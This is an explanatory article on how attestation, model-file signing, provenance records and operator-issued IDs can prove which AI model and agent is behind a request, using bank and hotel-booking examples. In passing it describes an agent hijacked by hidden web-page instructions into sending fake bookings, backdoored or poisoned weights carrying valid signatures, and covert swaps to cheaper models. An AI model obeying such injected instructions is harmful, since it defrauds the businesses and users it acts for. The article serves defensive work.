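# Hardware-anchored identity and attestation for AI models and agents

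## How a machine can prove what it is running

Hardware-anchored identity and attestation let an outsider check which company made a deployed AI system, which organisation runs it and whether it is the version that somebody approved. They rely on cryptographic signatures and, in their stronger forms, on keys that a manufacturer has put into a chip. Most of the technology predates today's AI systems. Engineers developed it so that company networks could block laptops with altered software, and later so that cloud customers could keep their data from the cloud provider.

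Suppose a bank receives a request to pay £40,000 out of a customer's account. The sender is an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans a task and calls other software to carry it out. The request comes with the name of a model, the name of the firm that runs the agent for the customer, and a version number that the bank's risk department has approved. The bank wants to know whether any of this is true. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) gives nearly the same example, in which a bank's system might refuse to transact with a machine not known to be in a good state. The document, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) issued as RFC 9334, supplies the common vocabulary for such checks. Asking the operator may not help much. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) asserts that most organisations cannot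 say what their own AI systems have access to, or who is responsible when these systems cause harm.

The bank has three questions, and no single tool can answer them all. The first is who made the model. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers fixed by training, and a developer can sign the file of weights once so that anybody can check the signature on any copy. The second is who operates the agent. The operator is a legal person and can't be identified by inspecting a computer, so somebody has to look up the firm and vouch for it. The third is whether this is the approved version, which depends on what one particular machine has loaded at the time of the request. "Version" here means the whole configuration, which is everything set before a run that shapes the system: weights, code, the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), tools, sampling settings, and any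 guardrails (separate programs that screen inputs and outputs).

Verifying who operates a model and verifying which model is running are separate problems, because a thief can run a genuine model and a reputable operator can quietly replace the approved model with a cheaper one. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) points out that after such a swap the operator's software would still produce well-formed, correctly signed records of the agent's actions, because the signature shows only that the software held a certain key. This is an old problem in computer security. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) observes that software cannot effectively verify itself, since malware with the same privileges as an antivirus program can switch that program off. The evidence therefore has to come from a source that the software being checked cannot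 tamper with.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a string that looks unrelated. In attestation, a *measurement* is the hash of some software, weights or settings. The bank can compare a measurement with a known one to learn whether two files are identical without holding the files, but it can't learn how much they differ. A corrected typo in the system prompt and a completely different model both produce a mismatch.

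There are more possible files than 256-bit strings, so some files must share a hash, and security depends on nobody being able to find two that do. This assumption can weaken over time. SHA-1, the hash function in older security chips, was designed so that an attacker would need about 2<sup>80</sup> evaluations to expect to find such a pair. Osborn and Challener report that by 2013 published attacks had reduced the estimate to about 2<sup>61.5</sup>, roughly 370,000 times less work. The next generation of chips therefore let manufacturers change the algorithm.

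A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature over a message, in practice over the message's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not who the holder is or whether the signed statement is true.

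A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer, that a given public key belongs to a given firm or device. If the bank doesn't know the issuer either, it looks for another certificate in which someone vouches for the issuer's key, and so on up the chain. The chain has to end at a key that the bank already holds and trusts. Birkholz and colleagues use the term "trust anchor" for such a key, together with the limits on what its owner may vouch for. To check a chain, the bank verifies every signature up to the anchor and confirms that no issuer has revoked a certificate in the chain. An agent's chain might run from its key to the firm that operates it and then to a commercial certificate authority, while a chip's chain runs from a key inside the chip to the manufacturer.

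Every chain of checks relies on the soundness of a component that nobody checks. This component, the *root of trust*, is usually a key fixed in a chip. Birkholz and colleagues reserve the term mostly for components that generate no evidence about themselves, so someone else has to vouch for them. They also want users to ask what the root consists of, because software that an attacker can rewrite is a much weaker root than code in read-only memory.

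### How a security chip records a boot

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that holds keys and records measurements of what a computer loads as it starts. It is a mature product, developed by an industry consortium called the Trusted Computing Group, whose specification for the chip, the *TPM 2.0 Library*, reached Version 185 in March 2026. According to Osborn and Challener, the chip's designers wanted it to add a dollar or less to the price of a PC, and they made it passive, so it responds only to commands from software on the computer.

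The important part is a small set of registers, the Platform Configuration Registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into one of them. It can only send the chip a measurement, and the chip then computes

new register = H(old register || measurement)

where H is the hash function and || means joining two strings end to end. Engineers call this operation *extending* the register. Because the hash runs one way, as Arthur and Challener, in *Platform Configuration Registers*, explain, nobody can take a measurement out again once it has gone in.

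In a measured boot, the first piece of code to run at power-on hashes the second piece, extends a register with the result, and only then runs it. The second piece does the same for the third. *Tree-formed Verification Data for Trusted Platforms* (2010) stresses that each component must measure its direct successor before executing it, so that no unrecorded code can run in between. The first piece, also a root of trust, has no predecessor to measure it. Manufacturers have to write-protect it, since an attacker who could rewrite it could send the chip the measurements of a clean machine.

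A small example shows why the result depends on every step. Real hashes are too long to work by hand, so this example uses two-digit values. H joins the old register and the measurement into a four-digit number and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 00. The measurements are 31 for the firmware, 58 for the bootloader (the program that starts the operating system) and 76 for the kernel (the core of the operating system). In the second column of results, the bootloader has been altered and its measurement is 59. In the last column, the components are the approved ones, but the kernel comes before the bootloader.

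| Step | Approved boot | Altered bootloader | Order swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0031 → 31 | 0031 → 31 | 0031 → 31 |
| 2 | 3158 → 54 | 3159 → 55 | 3176 → 72 |
| 3 | 5476 → **44** | 5576 → **47** | 7258 → **80** |

A distant party that expects 44 can tell from 47 or 80 that something about the boot was different.

The toy function also shows what kind of attack a real hash has to withstand. An altered bootloader controls what goes into the register next, so an attacker could program it to send 73 instead of the kernel's true 76. 5573 leaves a remainder of 44, which is the approved value. Finding 73 takes a minute with a pencil, but nobody knows a practical way to find the equivalent value for SHA-256. The bootloader can't hide its own alteration either, because the firmware recorded its measurement, 59, before it ran.

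One register can absorb any number of measurements, but its final value does not show which component went wrong. The computer therefore keeps a list of the individual measurements outside the chip, where there is room for it. The list needs no protection of its own. FIDIS, a European research network on digital identity, explains that tampering with the list will be detected because the digest of the original sequence is safe in the TPM. In the example, anyone who receives the list 31, 58, 76 can repeat the three steps and check whether the result matches the register's value. The PC specifications also divide the boot measurements among several registers. On older machines, according to strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events*, register 0 covers the built-in firmware, register 4 covers the bootloader code, and registers 8 to 15 are for the operating system.

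Secure Boot, the more familiar feature, has the firmware verify a signature on the bootloader before running it. Measured boot records the software that the computer loads without blocking any of it, and leaves someone else to decide how to respond. The computer can also act on the record locally. In Osborn and Challener's example, Microsoft's BitLocker ties the key for an encrypted disk to certain register values, so the disk stays locked if malware has changed the bootloader. An operator could tie an agent's signing key to an approved state in the same way.

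The chip itself also needs to be checked. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025), administrators previously had no cryptographic way to verify which firmware a TPM was running, so they assumed it was working correctly.

### What a trusted execution environment adds

A TPM records what the computer loaded, but it does not protect the program afterwards. Someone with full control of the machine can change the contents of memory an hour after a clean boot, and the TPM's registers will stay the same unless some component measures the change. This is a serious gap for an AI agent in a rented data centre. Cloud providers divide each physical machine into virtual machines, one or more per customer, and control them with a program called a hypervisor. The hypervisor can normally read and rewrite everything in a customer's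 virtual machine. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) explains that standard encryption protects data on disk and data travelling over a network, but not data in use, meaning data that a program has loaded into memory.

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a region of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and whose contents it can attest. A TEE that holds a whole virtual machine is called a *confidential VM*. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version in detail. A small separate processor on the same chip generates an encryption key for each confidential VM and never releases it to the hypervisor. The chip encrypts data before sending it to main memory. The hardware also detects attempts to swap pages of memory, restore old contents or redirect addresses, which an attacker who controls the hypervisor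 could otherwise do without breaking the encryption. At launch, the small processor measures the virtual machine's initial contents, and it can later sign a report with a key derived from fuses set during manufacture. Intel's equivalent, TDX, works similarly, and Cheng and colleagues list comparable designs from IBM, Arm and the RISC-V community.

Unlike a TPM alone, the hardware measures the customer's virtual machine without requiring the bank to trust the host's hypervisor, and it protects what it measured from that hypervisor while the agent runs. The launch measurement covers only the virtual machine's initial state, so anything added later needs a separate measurement. Large models also do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors, which are outside this protected boundary and need their own attestation.

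The design also shifts trust more than it removes it. Asad and colleagues, who work for a confidential-computing firm, acknowledge that users of AMD's system must trust AMD's manufacturing, key handling and firmware, and must trust whoever houses the machine not to attack the chip physically. The host is usually the cloud provider, so users must still trust the provider with the hardware even though they don't have to trust its hypervisor. Intel's customers can read the source code of the central software module, but Cheng and colleagues note that customers must still trust that the copy Intel signed matches that code. These assumptions have sometimes failed. For example, researchers have extracted the secret used to derive attestation keys from first-generation SEV-SNP chips.

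### One attestation from start to finish

In *remote attestation*, a machine uses a signed report to show a distant party what it has loaded. The RATS architecture calls the machine that reports on itself the *attester* and its signed report the evidence. The *verifier* appraises the evidence and issues an attestation result, which the *relying party* acts on. An *endorser*, typically the chip manufacturer, vouches for the attester's hardware, and a *reference value provider* supplies the approved measurements, called reference values. In the running example, the bank is the relying party and the operator's confidential VM is the attester. The developer or an auditor might supply the reference values. The bank can run its own verifier or pay someone else to run one, but it gains little if the verifier belongs to the operator.

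The verifier first generates an unpredictable random number, called a *nonce*, and sends it to the operator's machine. Without the nonce, the operator could save a report made while the approved version was running and keep sending it after switching to another version.

The machine passes the nonce to its TPM or to the secure processor of its TEE. A TPM hashes the register values together with the nonce and signs the hash with a key reserved for this purpose. The machine returns the signed report, the key's certificates and, for a TPM, the list of individual measurements.

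To establish that the signing key belongs to real hardware, the verifier follows the certificates from that key up to the manufacturer's key, which it holds as a trust anchor, and checks for revocations. It then verifies the signature on the report and checks that the nonce is the one it sent. If these checks pass, the verifier knows that a genuine chip produced the report after the challenge went out, but not yet whether to trust the software.

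The verifier compares each reported measurement with an approved reference value and, in the simplest case, accepts only an exact match. Birkholz and colleagues allow other rules, such as membership of an approved set, which suits an operator that is halfway through an upgrade and is running two approved versions. The comparison is only as reliable as the approval, because the hardware will correctly measure an image that contains a backdoor. Asad and colleagues therefore describe the measurement as "identity, not behavior", and someone else has to determine whether the image is bad.

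Finally, the verifier signs its result, and the bank decides whether to pay, pay only up to a lower limit, or refuse. A positive result may not be enough. Birkholz and colleagues mention a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. Likewise, the bank may be satisfied that the approved version of the agent is running but not know who is running it, so it also needs to check the operator's certificate.

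In the RATS background-check model, the agent's machine sends its evidence to the bank, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. In the passport model, the machine gets a result from the verifier beforehand and presents it to the bank and other relying parties. The passport model saves work when one agent deals with hundreds of firms a day, but the result ages between issue and use. Some ageing is unavoidable in either model. A nonce proves that the chip signed the report recently, but the measurements in it may date from a boot weeks ago, and the machine's state may change just after the chip signs. The bank has to decide how old a report it will accept.

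Sokolov tested a version of this exchange for an AI agent on a software TPM, with one register holding a stand-in for the model's measurement. The verifier accepted the report when it contained the expected value and a fresh nonce. When he changed the model's value, the signature was still valid but the registers no longer matched the reference. When he replayed the earlier report against a new nonce, the freshness check failed. The signature also covered a hash of the agent's recorded action, so a forged action attached to a genuine report failed too. He acknowledges that the test was modest: it ran on a single workstation with no real security chip, a simplified verifier and a made-up digest in place of actual weights. It shows that the protocol's logic works for this purpose, but not how well real hardware resists attack.

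As his stand-in value suggests, the operator must arrange for the machine to measure the model's weights. An ordinary measured boot covers the firmware, bootloader and operating system, but not the model. Without the extra measurement, the machine can pass every check above while the report contains nothing about the model. Sokolov notes that not all deployments measure the weights.

People who want AI agents to carry proof of origin disagree about how much proof the bank needs. Some think it is enough to have a developer's signature on the model file and a named operator whom the bank can sue. Others would tie each agent to a key inside a physical device, so that nobody can copy its identity to another machine. A stricter group argues that the bank can know what it is dealing with only through an attestation of the running system, including measurements of its weights, code and settings.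 Others would rather test the model from outside, by sending it chosen questions and comparing its answers with those of the approved version.

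## Signed model files: tracing weights to their developer

When a developer signs its model weights, anyone with a copy can detect changes to them without a special chip. Google (2023) argued that inspecting a model isn't enough to establish whether someone has planted bad behaviour in it, so users have to know where it came from. According to *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), a participant at an industry meeting in September 2024 still described verifying a downloaded model's author as an open problem.

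*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a "claimant model", in which a developer publishes a signed claim about an AI model. A user decides whether to trust the developer, then checks the signature, and trusts the developer less in future if the claim turns out to be false. The signature stops the developer from disowning the claim later but doesn't prevent the claim from being false, so the arrangement works best when the developer has a reputation or assets to lose.

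The main tool for signing model files comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced version 1.0 in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the tool's signature format two months later.

### Signing and checking a model

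A developer might release a model as four files: two of weights, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. The signing program hashes every file and lists the names and hashes in one document, the *manifest*. It puts the manifest into a fixed layout, so that the same files always produce the same bytes, and signs the result. Altering or swapping any file then causes a mismatch. If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could pair the current weights with an old configuration that also has a genuine signature. CoSAI notes that hashing the files separately lets the program process several at once and lets users check only the files they need. The program saves the signature in its own file next to the model, so it works with any model format.

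Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) lists four ways to sign a model: with a bare key, with a certificate the developer issues to itself, with a certificate from an outside authority, or through Sigstore, a free public signing service. The first three usually require the developer to guard a private key for years. Sigstore replaces that key with a login. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the training system proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority, which issues a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The certificate ties the signing key to an account, which may belong to a person or an automated training job.

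Sigstore then records the signature and the certificate in a *transparency log*, a public append-only record where outsiders can detect any change to an entry. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. To prove that a log of a million entries contains a given signature, the operator supplies about 20 hashes, from which a checker can recompute that final hash. The entry also lets users confirm the signature long after the certificate has expired.

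A thief or a rogue employee can still sign a model in the company's name. The log makes that signature visible, but someone at the company has to notice it. Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* asks signers to watch the log for unexpected uses of their identity and mentions an automated monitor that is still in development.

To verify the model, a user first tells the program whose signature to expect, because anyone can alter the weights and put a valid signature on them under their own name. The program then checks the signature and certificate, rehashes the files on disk, and compares each hash with the manifest. CoSAI recommends checking right after download and ideally again just before loading the model into memory.

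Hashing time matters for large models. For models of a terabyte or more, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) calls CPU-based methods impractical for real-time checks at every stage of a model's life. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that hashing the model in a separate pass after download added up to 53% to delivery time, while hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1%. The first check can therefore add almost no delay, but a second one before loading still takes time.

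### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs all versions of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, although its *Signature verification* page describes model signing as experimental. HiddenLayer, a security firm whose staff help lead the OpenSSF project, says Google's model-sharing site Kaggle is adopting the format too. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) classes the software's October 2025 release as alpha, an early stage of development.

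Signature checking lags behind signing. NVIDIA's software for running models compares checksums automatically, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* leaves the signature check to the customer, who has to work out which version of the model the software uses, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run the verification program. Customers who follow the instructions download all three files from NVIDIA's NGC service, so an attacker who took over that service could replace them together. Only a customer who had kept an earlier copy of the certificate would notice.

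These instructions use Llama 3.1 70B, a model made by Meta, as their example. The customer checks the model against NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check shows that NVIDIA published the file, but the customer still has to trust NVIDIA to have obtained the right weights from Meta. A signature therefore traces a file to its signer, who may be a distributor rather than the developer.

Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe, a platform for running models on clusters of machines, also found that enforcement at the point of use is still manual. Clusters often have tools that refuse to start ordinary software without a valid signature, but in the usual setup the platform downloads the model after those tools approve the job, so they don't check the weights. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an add-on that checks signed models on such clusters. Kliukovkin has proposed building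 the check into KServe's own downloader, which handles all the model files on this path, but the proposal is still under review.

### Linking a derived model to its source

Few users run a large open model exactly as its developer released it. *Quantization* stores each weight in fewer bits, typically 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on new examples. Both change the hash, so the developer's signature no longer matches. CoSAI therefore wants whoever makes the new version to sign it and link it to the old one. At a minimum, the linking record needs the hashes of both versions and a description of how the new one was made.

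Software engineers already produce such records, which they call provenance. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a user can rely on them. At level 1 of its build track, the producer supplies a record of how it built the software. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the record. At level 3, the service also isolates each build and keeps its signing key away from the people whose code it runs. For a model, the "build" is the training run or the conversion. Google Cloud points out that this makes training datasets a new class of dependency, and that the tools for storing and tracking them are less mature than those for code. The levels grade the process and its record, so a model trained on poisoned data could still have level 3 provenance.

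A signature does not prove that a quantized file was made faithfully from the original weights. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest party can sign a file containing a backdoor as easily as an honest one can sign a faithful copy. Ordinary software can be checked by repeating the build and comparing the bytes, which works for over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux. To find out whether the same check is possible for quantized models, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for such models. Of the 198 with usable files, none recorded enough about the software environment for an outsider to repeat the conversion from the record alone, partly because GGUF has no field for this information.

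Rounding is part of the obstacle. Some processors compute a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With two significant digits, 1.2 × 1.2 + 0.12 comes to 1.6 by the first method and 1.5 by the second. During quantization, a difference like this can change the scale the program chooses for a block of weights, which changes the stored bytes. Two honest people can therefore get different hashes from the same source.

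Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight quantized files from four models. The publishers' descriptions were enough to rebuild only one. After adding the missing rounding behaviour and the number format of each part of the model, they reproduced the weights exactly in seven of the eight files on an x86 machine and five on an Arm machine. In a separate test on one model, a compiler setting that forces the two-step rounding made the two machines produce matching weights, with no measurable loss of quality. They also tried to recompute one publisher's calibration statistics, which guide the quantization, but none of the 186 sets of values matched. Publishers would have to supply the statistics file and include its hash in the record.

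These results are encouraging for the signature view, because most of the missing information is small and easy to publish. Where recomputing is impractical, a TEE could sign a statement of which program quantized which file, but this requires special hardware, which recomputing does not. Fine-tuning is harder to check, since an outsider would need the training data and have to repeat the training. Exact recomputation also can't catch weights that an attacker has designed to behave well at full precision and badly after an honest quantization.

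### A proposed chain from training data to answer

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes linking all of these records and adding a signature to every answer the model gives. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the IETF, and has no standing as a standard. Its first version, dated 31 March 2026, carried an expiry date of 2 October 2026. It is useful here as an example of a complete chain:

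| Record | What the signer commits to | Link to the previous record |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | One hash covering all documents; statements about licences and screening | None |
| Weights | Hash of the weights; model name and version | Hash of the training-data record |
| Quantization, if any | Hashes of both versions and of the tool; error in each layer | Hash of the weights record |
| Deployment | Hash of the deployed weights; public key for signing answers; hardware attestation | Hash of the weights or quantization record |
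| Answer | Hashes of the request, the answer and the weights; time and nonce | Name of the deployment |

Suppose the bank receives a payment request generated by a model that uses this system. The bank looks up the provider's public key, verifies the signature on the answer, checks that the answer is less than about five minutes old, and confirms that it hasn't seen the nonce before. It can then compare the weight hash with the approved one. An auditor could follow the links back to the training data. The training documents form a Merkle tree, so the developer could prove that one document was in the list without revealing the others. In Sharif's example of 15 million documents, the proof would need 24 hashes.

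The links show that the records belong together, but the records could still be false. A developer could hash one collection of documents and train on another, and comparing the weights with the hash would not reveal this. Proof that a licensed document was on the list also doesn't rule out training on unlicensed documents that the developer left off it.

The signature on each answer has a similar weakness. The provider's own software fills in the weight hash, so the signature can't expose a secret switch to a cheaper model, which Sharif lists among the threats. The hardware attestation in the deployment record could help, but his procedure for checking the whole chain has no step for appraising it and no separate step for the quantization record.

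For quantization, Sharif relies on limits to the error in each layer. Liu and Tsai found that a targeted edit can evade statistical checks of this kind, so they insist on recomputing the file exactly. They add that a hash of the quantization tool identifies the program, but someone with a different machine can't learn from the hash how to build an equivalent program.

### When the signature is valid and the model is wrong

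Sharif acknowledges that an attacker who obtained the provider's root key could forge the entire chain. Short-lived certificates reduce this danger, but an attacker who takes over the account used to obtain them could still sign files as the developer. An attack can also succeed without a stolen key. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code while the company was building its software, and the company then signed the result with its own key. Customers who checked the signature would have found it valid.

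CoSAI wants developers to sign a model at the end of training and again at publication, because an insider could alter the weights in between. NVIDIA signs just before publishing, so its signature doesn't show whether the weights were altered before then. A signature also stays valid after the developer discovers a flaw in the model, so users who want the current version have to check for it separately.

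Signing helps a developer show that it never released an altered file, but if the genuine file causes harm, the signature also helps the injured party show where it came from. CoSAI therefore goes too far in claiming that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, which applies the same format to folders of instructions and scripts for agents, is more careful and states that signing does not prove a skill is safe.

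The model file in use may also not be the one that was checked. Kliukovkin's design checks the weights once, when the job starts, and another program with write access to the same storage could change them afterwards. If the model server restarts on its own, it loads the stored files without a new check. An operator can limit who has access, but this doesn't protect the bank from the operator.

The bank receives a payment request, not the model's weights, so it has no files to hash. The operator can use the developer's signature to check that it downloaded the right file. But unless the bank tests the model's answers or obtains an attestation from the machine, it has only the operator's word that this file is running. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) adds that two deployments of the same weights share one model-level identity, even if different prompts make them behave differently.

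## Identifiers issued and vouched for by the operator

Even if a bank knew which model it was dealing with, it would not know which of the many agents running that model had sent a payment request, or whom to hold responsible if the payment was wrong. People who favour signatures and accountable operators want the organisation that runs each agent to name it, sign the name, and answer for what the agent does.

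*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its own online chatbot. The airline lost because the chatbot was part of its digital infrastructure. An agent that uses another company's service is operating outside its operator's infrastructure, so it has to provide proof of who operates it.

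*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed the basic design, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) placed it in a larger set of tools for managing agents. Alan Chan co-wrote both papers and the one by South and colleagues, so agreement among the three is not independent support.

### What an ID contains

In the 2024 proposal, an ID has two parts. The *identifier* is a unique string that refers to one instance, meaning one running copy of an AI system with its own user and history, such as a single chat session. The *attributes* are any information, or links to information, that might help someone decide how to deal with that instance.

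Suppose a travel firm runs agents that book hotels, and a customer's agent contacts a hotel's booking system. The agent's identifier might be "booker-2.1:4471". All agents on that version of the firm's system share the part before the colon, and the number after it is unique to this customer's agent. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest linking three attributes to the identifier: a system card (a document describing a system and how it performed in tests), a database of past incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. The hotel would also want the firm's name.

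The firm has to give each instance its own identifier because two instances of one system can behave very differently. Priya's agent might read a web page containing hidden instructions and send the hotel hundreds of fake bookings, while the firm's other agents work normally. The identifier lets the hotel block and report 4471, and lets the firm stop that agent without stopping the rest. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues compare the identifier to the number an operating system gives each running program, which lets an administrator monitor or restrict that program alone.

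Existing labels do this badly. An API key, the password-like string that software presents to an online service, usually identifies a user or device to that service only. The hotel and an airline therefore can't tell that the same faulty agent is causing problems for both. User accounts don't distinguish between two agents that belong to one person, and several people can share an internet address. Many companies don't tell their own agents apart either. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as having identities of their own.

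Agents can also start other agents. If Priya's agent starts a second one to look for flights, the new agent gets its own identifier and a link back to 4471. In a scenario from the 2024 paper, a user has one agent start many others, some through different operators, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each caller's ID with the call record, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues caution that IDs might only save time, since the police could instead ask internet providers to trace the calls. The scammer could also choose operators that issue no IDs. Even an operator that issues them would probably not notice if a user copied an old conversation by hand into a new session.

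### Three attacks on a booking agent

The hotel can rely on the ID only if four conditions hold: the ID that arrived is the one its author created, the ID names its real author, the ID belongs to the agent making the request, and the hotel trusts the author, which here is the travel firm. An attacker can try to violate any of the first three, and for each attack Chan and colleagues name an existing technology that could stop it.

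In *tampering*, the attacker changes the ID on its way to the hotel, for example by replacing the link to the incident database with a link to a clean one. TLS, the protocol that protects web pages and most other internet traffic, prevents this. The two ends of the connection share keys that nobody in between has, so the hotel's system would reject an altered message.

In *ID spoofing*, the attacker writes a new ID in the travel firm's name and sends it from his own computer. TLS doesn't prevent this, because the attacker is one end of the connection and nothing is altered in transit. The firm can prevent it by signing every ID it issues and including a certificate that shows the key is the firm's. The attacker can't produce that signature without the firm's private key, so the hotel would reject his ID.

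In *instance spoofing*, an attacker attaches a genuine ID to his own agent. He might obtain the ID by running a hotel that Priya's agent once contacted. The signature is valid because the firm did sign that ID, so the firm has to bind the ID to each request. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard for recording where images and other content came from, which ties each signed record to one piece of content. Similarly, the firm could sign a hash of "one room, three nights, Lisbon" together with the ID. If the attacker moved the ID to a request for thirty rooms, the hash would no longer match.

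He could still resend the original request unless the firm includes a time and a nonce in what it signs. Otsuka and colleagues describe an Internet-Draft called AIMS in which the agent signs each request separately, and the signature covers the action, the address, the time and a nonce. The draft's security section was still a placeholder in April 2026.

An agent can do harm even when all three defences work. If hidden instructions have taken over Priya's agent, the connection is still secure, the signature is still genuine, and the firm's own software still binds the ID to the harmful request. The ID then helps only with finding and stopping the agent. The remaining condition, trust in the author, has no technical defence. Chan and colleagues set it aside, along with the question of whether the attributes are accurate.

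### How a customer authorises an agent

The firm's signature does not show that Priya asked for the booking. Under what South and colleagues call *authenticated delegation*, the hotel can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person permitted the action. They build on OAuth 2.0, a protocol that lets people give one online service access to their data on another, and on OpenID Connect, an extension that handles logins. The company that confirms a login, such as Google, is called the OpenID provider.

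Priya logs in with her provider and registers her agent there. An AI company could do the registration automatically when she creates the agent. She then signs a new kind of token, which authorises the agent to act for her, and the agent presents three tokens to the hotel:

| Token | Who stands behind it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| User ID token | The OpenID provider signs it | Information about Priya from her login |
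| Agent-ID token | The agent's owner controls the keys; the provider holds the registration | The agent's unique identifier and, optionally, its documentation, abilities and limits |
| Delegation token | Priya signs it | References to the other two tokens, such as their hashes; what the agent may do; when the permission ends or where to check whether she has revoked it |

Suppose Priya allows the agent to spend up to £600 and sets the permission to expire on Friday. The hotel checks the user and agent tokens with the provider, verifies Priya's signature, and confirms that the hashes match the tokens it received. It then compares the request with the limit and the date. Someone who stole the delegation token couldn't use it with a different agent, because that agent's token would have a different hash. If the hotel asks for proof that the agent holds its private key, a thief who copied all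 three tokens would still need that key.

Priya could instead type her card number into the prompt and tell the agent to spend no more than £600. The limit would depend on the model following her instruction, and hidden instructions on a web page might override that limit. South and colleagues would rather have the booking service store the card and enforce the limit. For more complicated permissions, they suggest that the user write them in ordinary language and a language model translate them into formal access rules. The user would then approve the rules before conventional software enforces them. They acknowledge that users may miss errors in the translation. Their scheme also makes users sign in separately for each service and lets the provider see where each agent goes.

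Delegation is harder to manage when it passes through several agents. Priya's agent might ask a taxi company's agent to arrange an airport transfer, and that agent might hand the job to a third. Each step should narrow the permissions. OAuth handles one step well, and some newer tokens list the user and the acting agent separately. But Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a longer chain trace the authority back to the original person. *aiAuthZ* (2026) adds that established schemes attach identity to a program, a session, a token or a tool's definition, rather than to each call an agent makes to a tool. A hotel would need identity attached to each call to know who is behind a particular booking.

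### How an operator issues credentials to its software

The firm also needs a safe way to give keys to its own software. If it stored a permanent password with the program, anyone who copied the files could pose as the booking system. Cloud companies faced this problem before AI agents existed, and many solved it with SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a set of open standards for naming running programs and services, which engineers call *workloads*. According to *AIP* (2026), Uber, Stripe and Netflix use SPIFFE in production.

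A SPIFFE name looks like a web address and consists of the organisation's domain followed by a path such as "/hotel-booker". *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) describes how SPIRE, the standard software for issuing these names, establishes trust in two stages. The firm runs a helper program on each of its machines and a central server that signs credentials. The helper first proves to the server which machine it is on. When the booking software later requests a credential, the helper identifies it through the operating system, or through the platform that schedules the firm's programs, rather than by a password.

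Otsuka and colleagues list some of the properties SPIRE can check: the user account the program runs under, the hash of the container image (the package of files the program started from), and details of the cloud machine. If these match what the firm registered for "hotel-booker", the program receives a private key and a certificate with that name. Another program on the same machine can't get the key and certificate just by requesting them.

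The certificates typically last an hour or less, according to the *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* from CNCF TAG Security, an advisory group for cloud software. A stolen key therefore soon becomes useless. SPIRE makes such short lifetimes practical by replacing keys automatically. SPIFFE also supports signed tokens but recommends certificates where possible, because anyone who intercepts a token can use it to impersonate the program.

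To check the firm's certificates, the hotel needs the firm's public keys. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025) explains that two organisations can *federate* by exchanging the public keys that verify their credentials. The hotel can then confirm that the travel firm's server gave the name "hotel-booker" to the program at the other end of the connection, but it can't repeat the checks the server made before giving that name. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this a significant challenge for agents, because SPIFFE depends on knowing and controlling the infrastructure, and agents work across companies that share no infrastructure.

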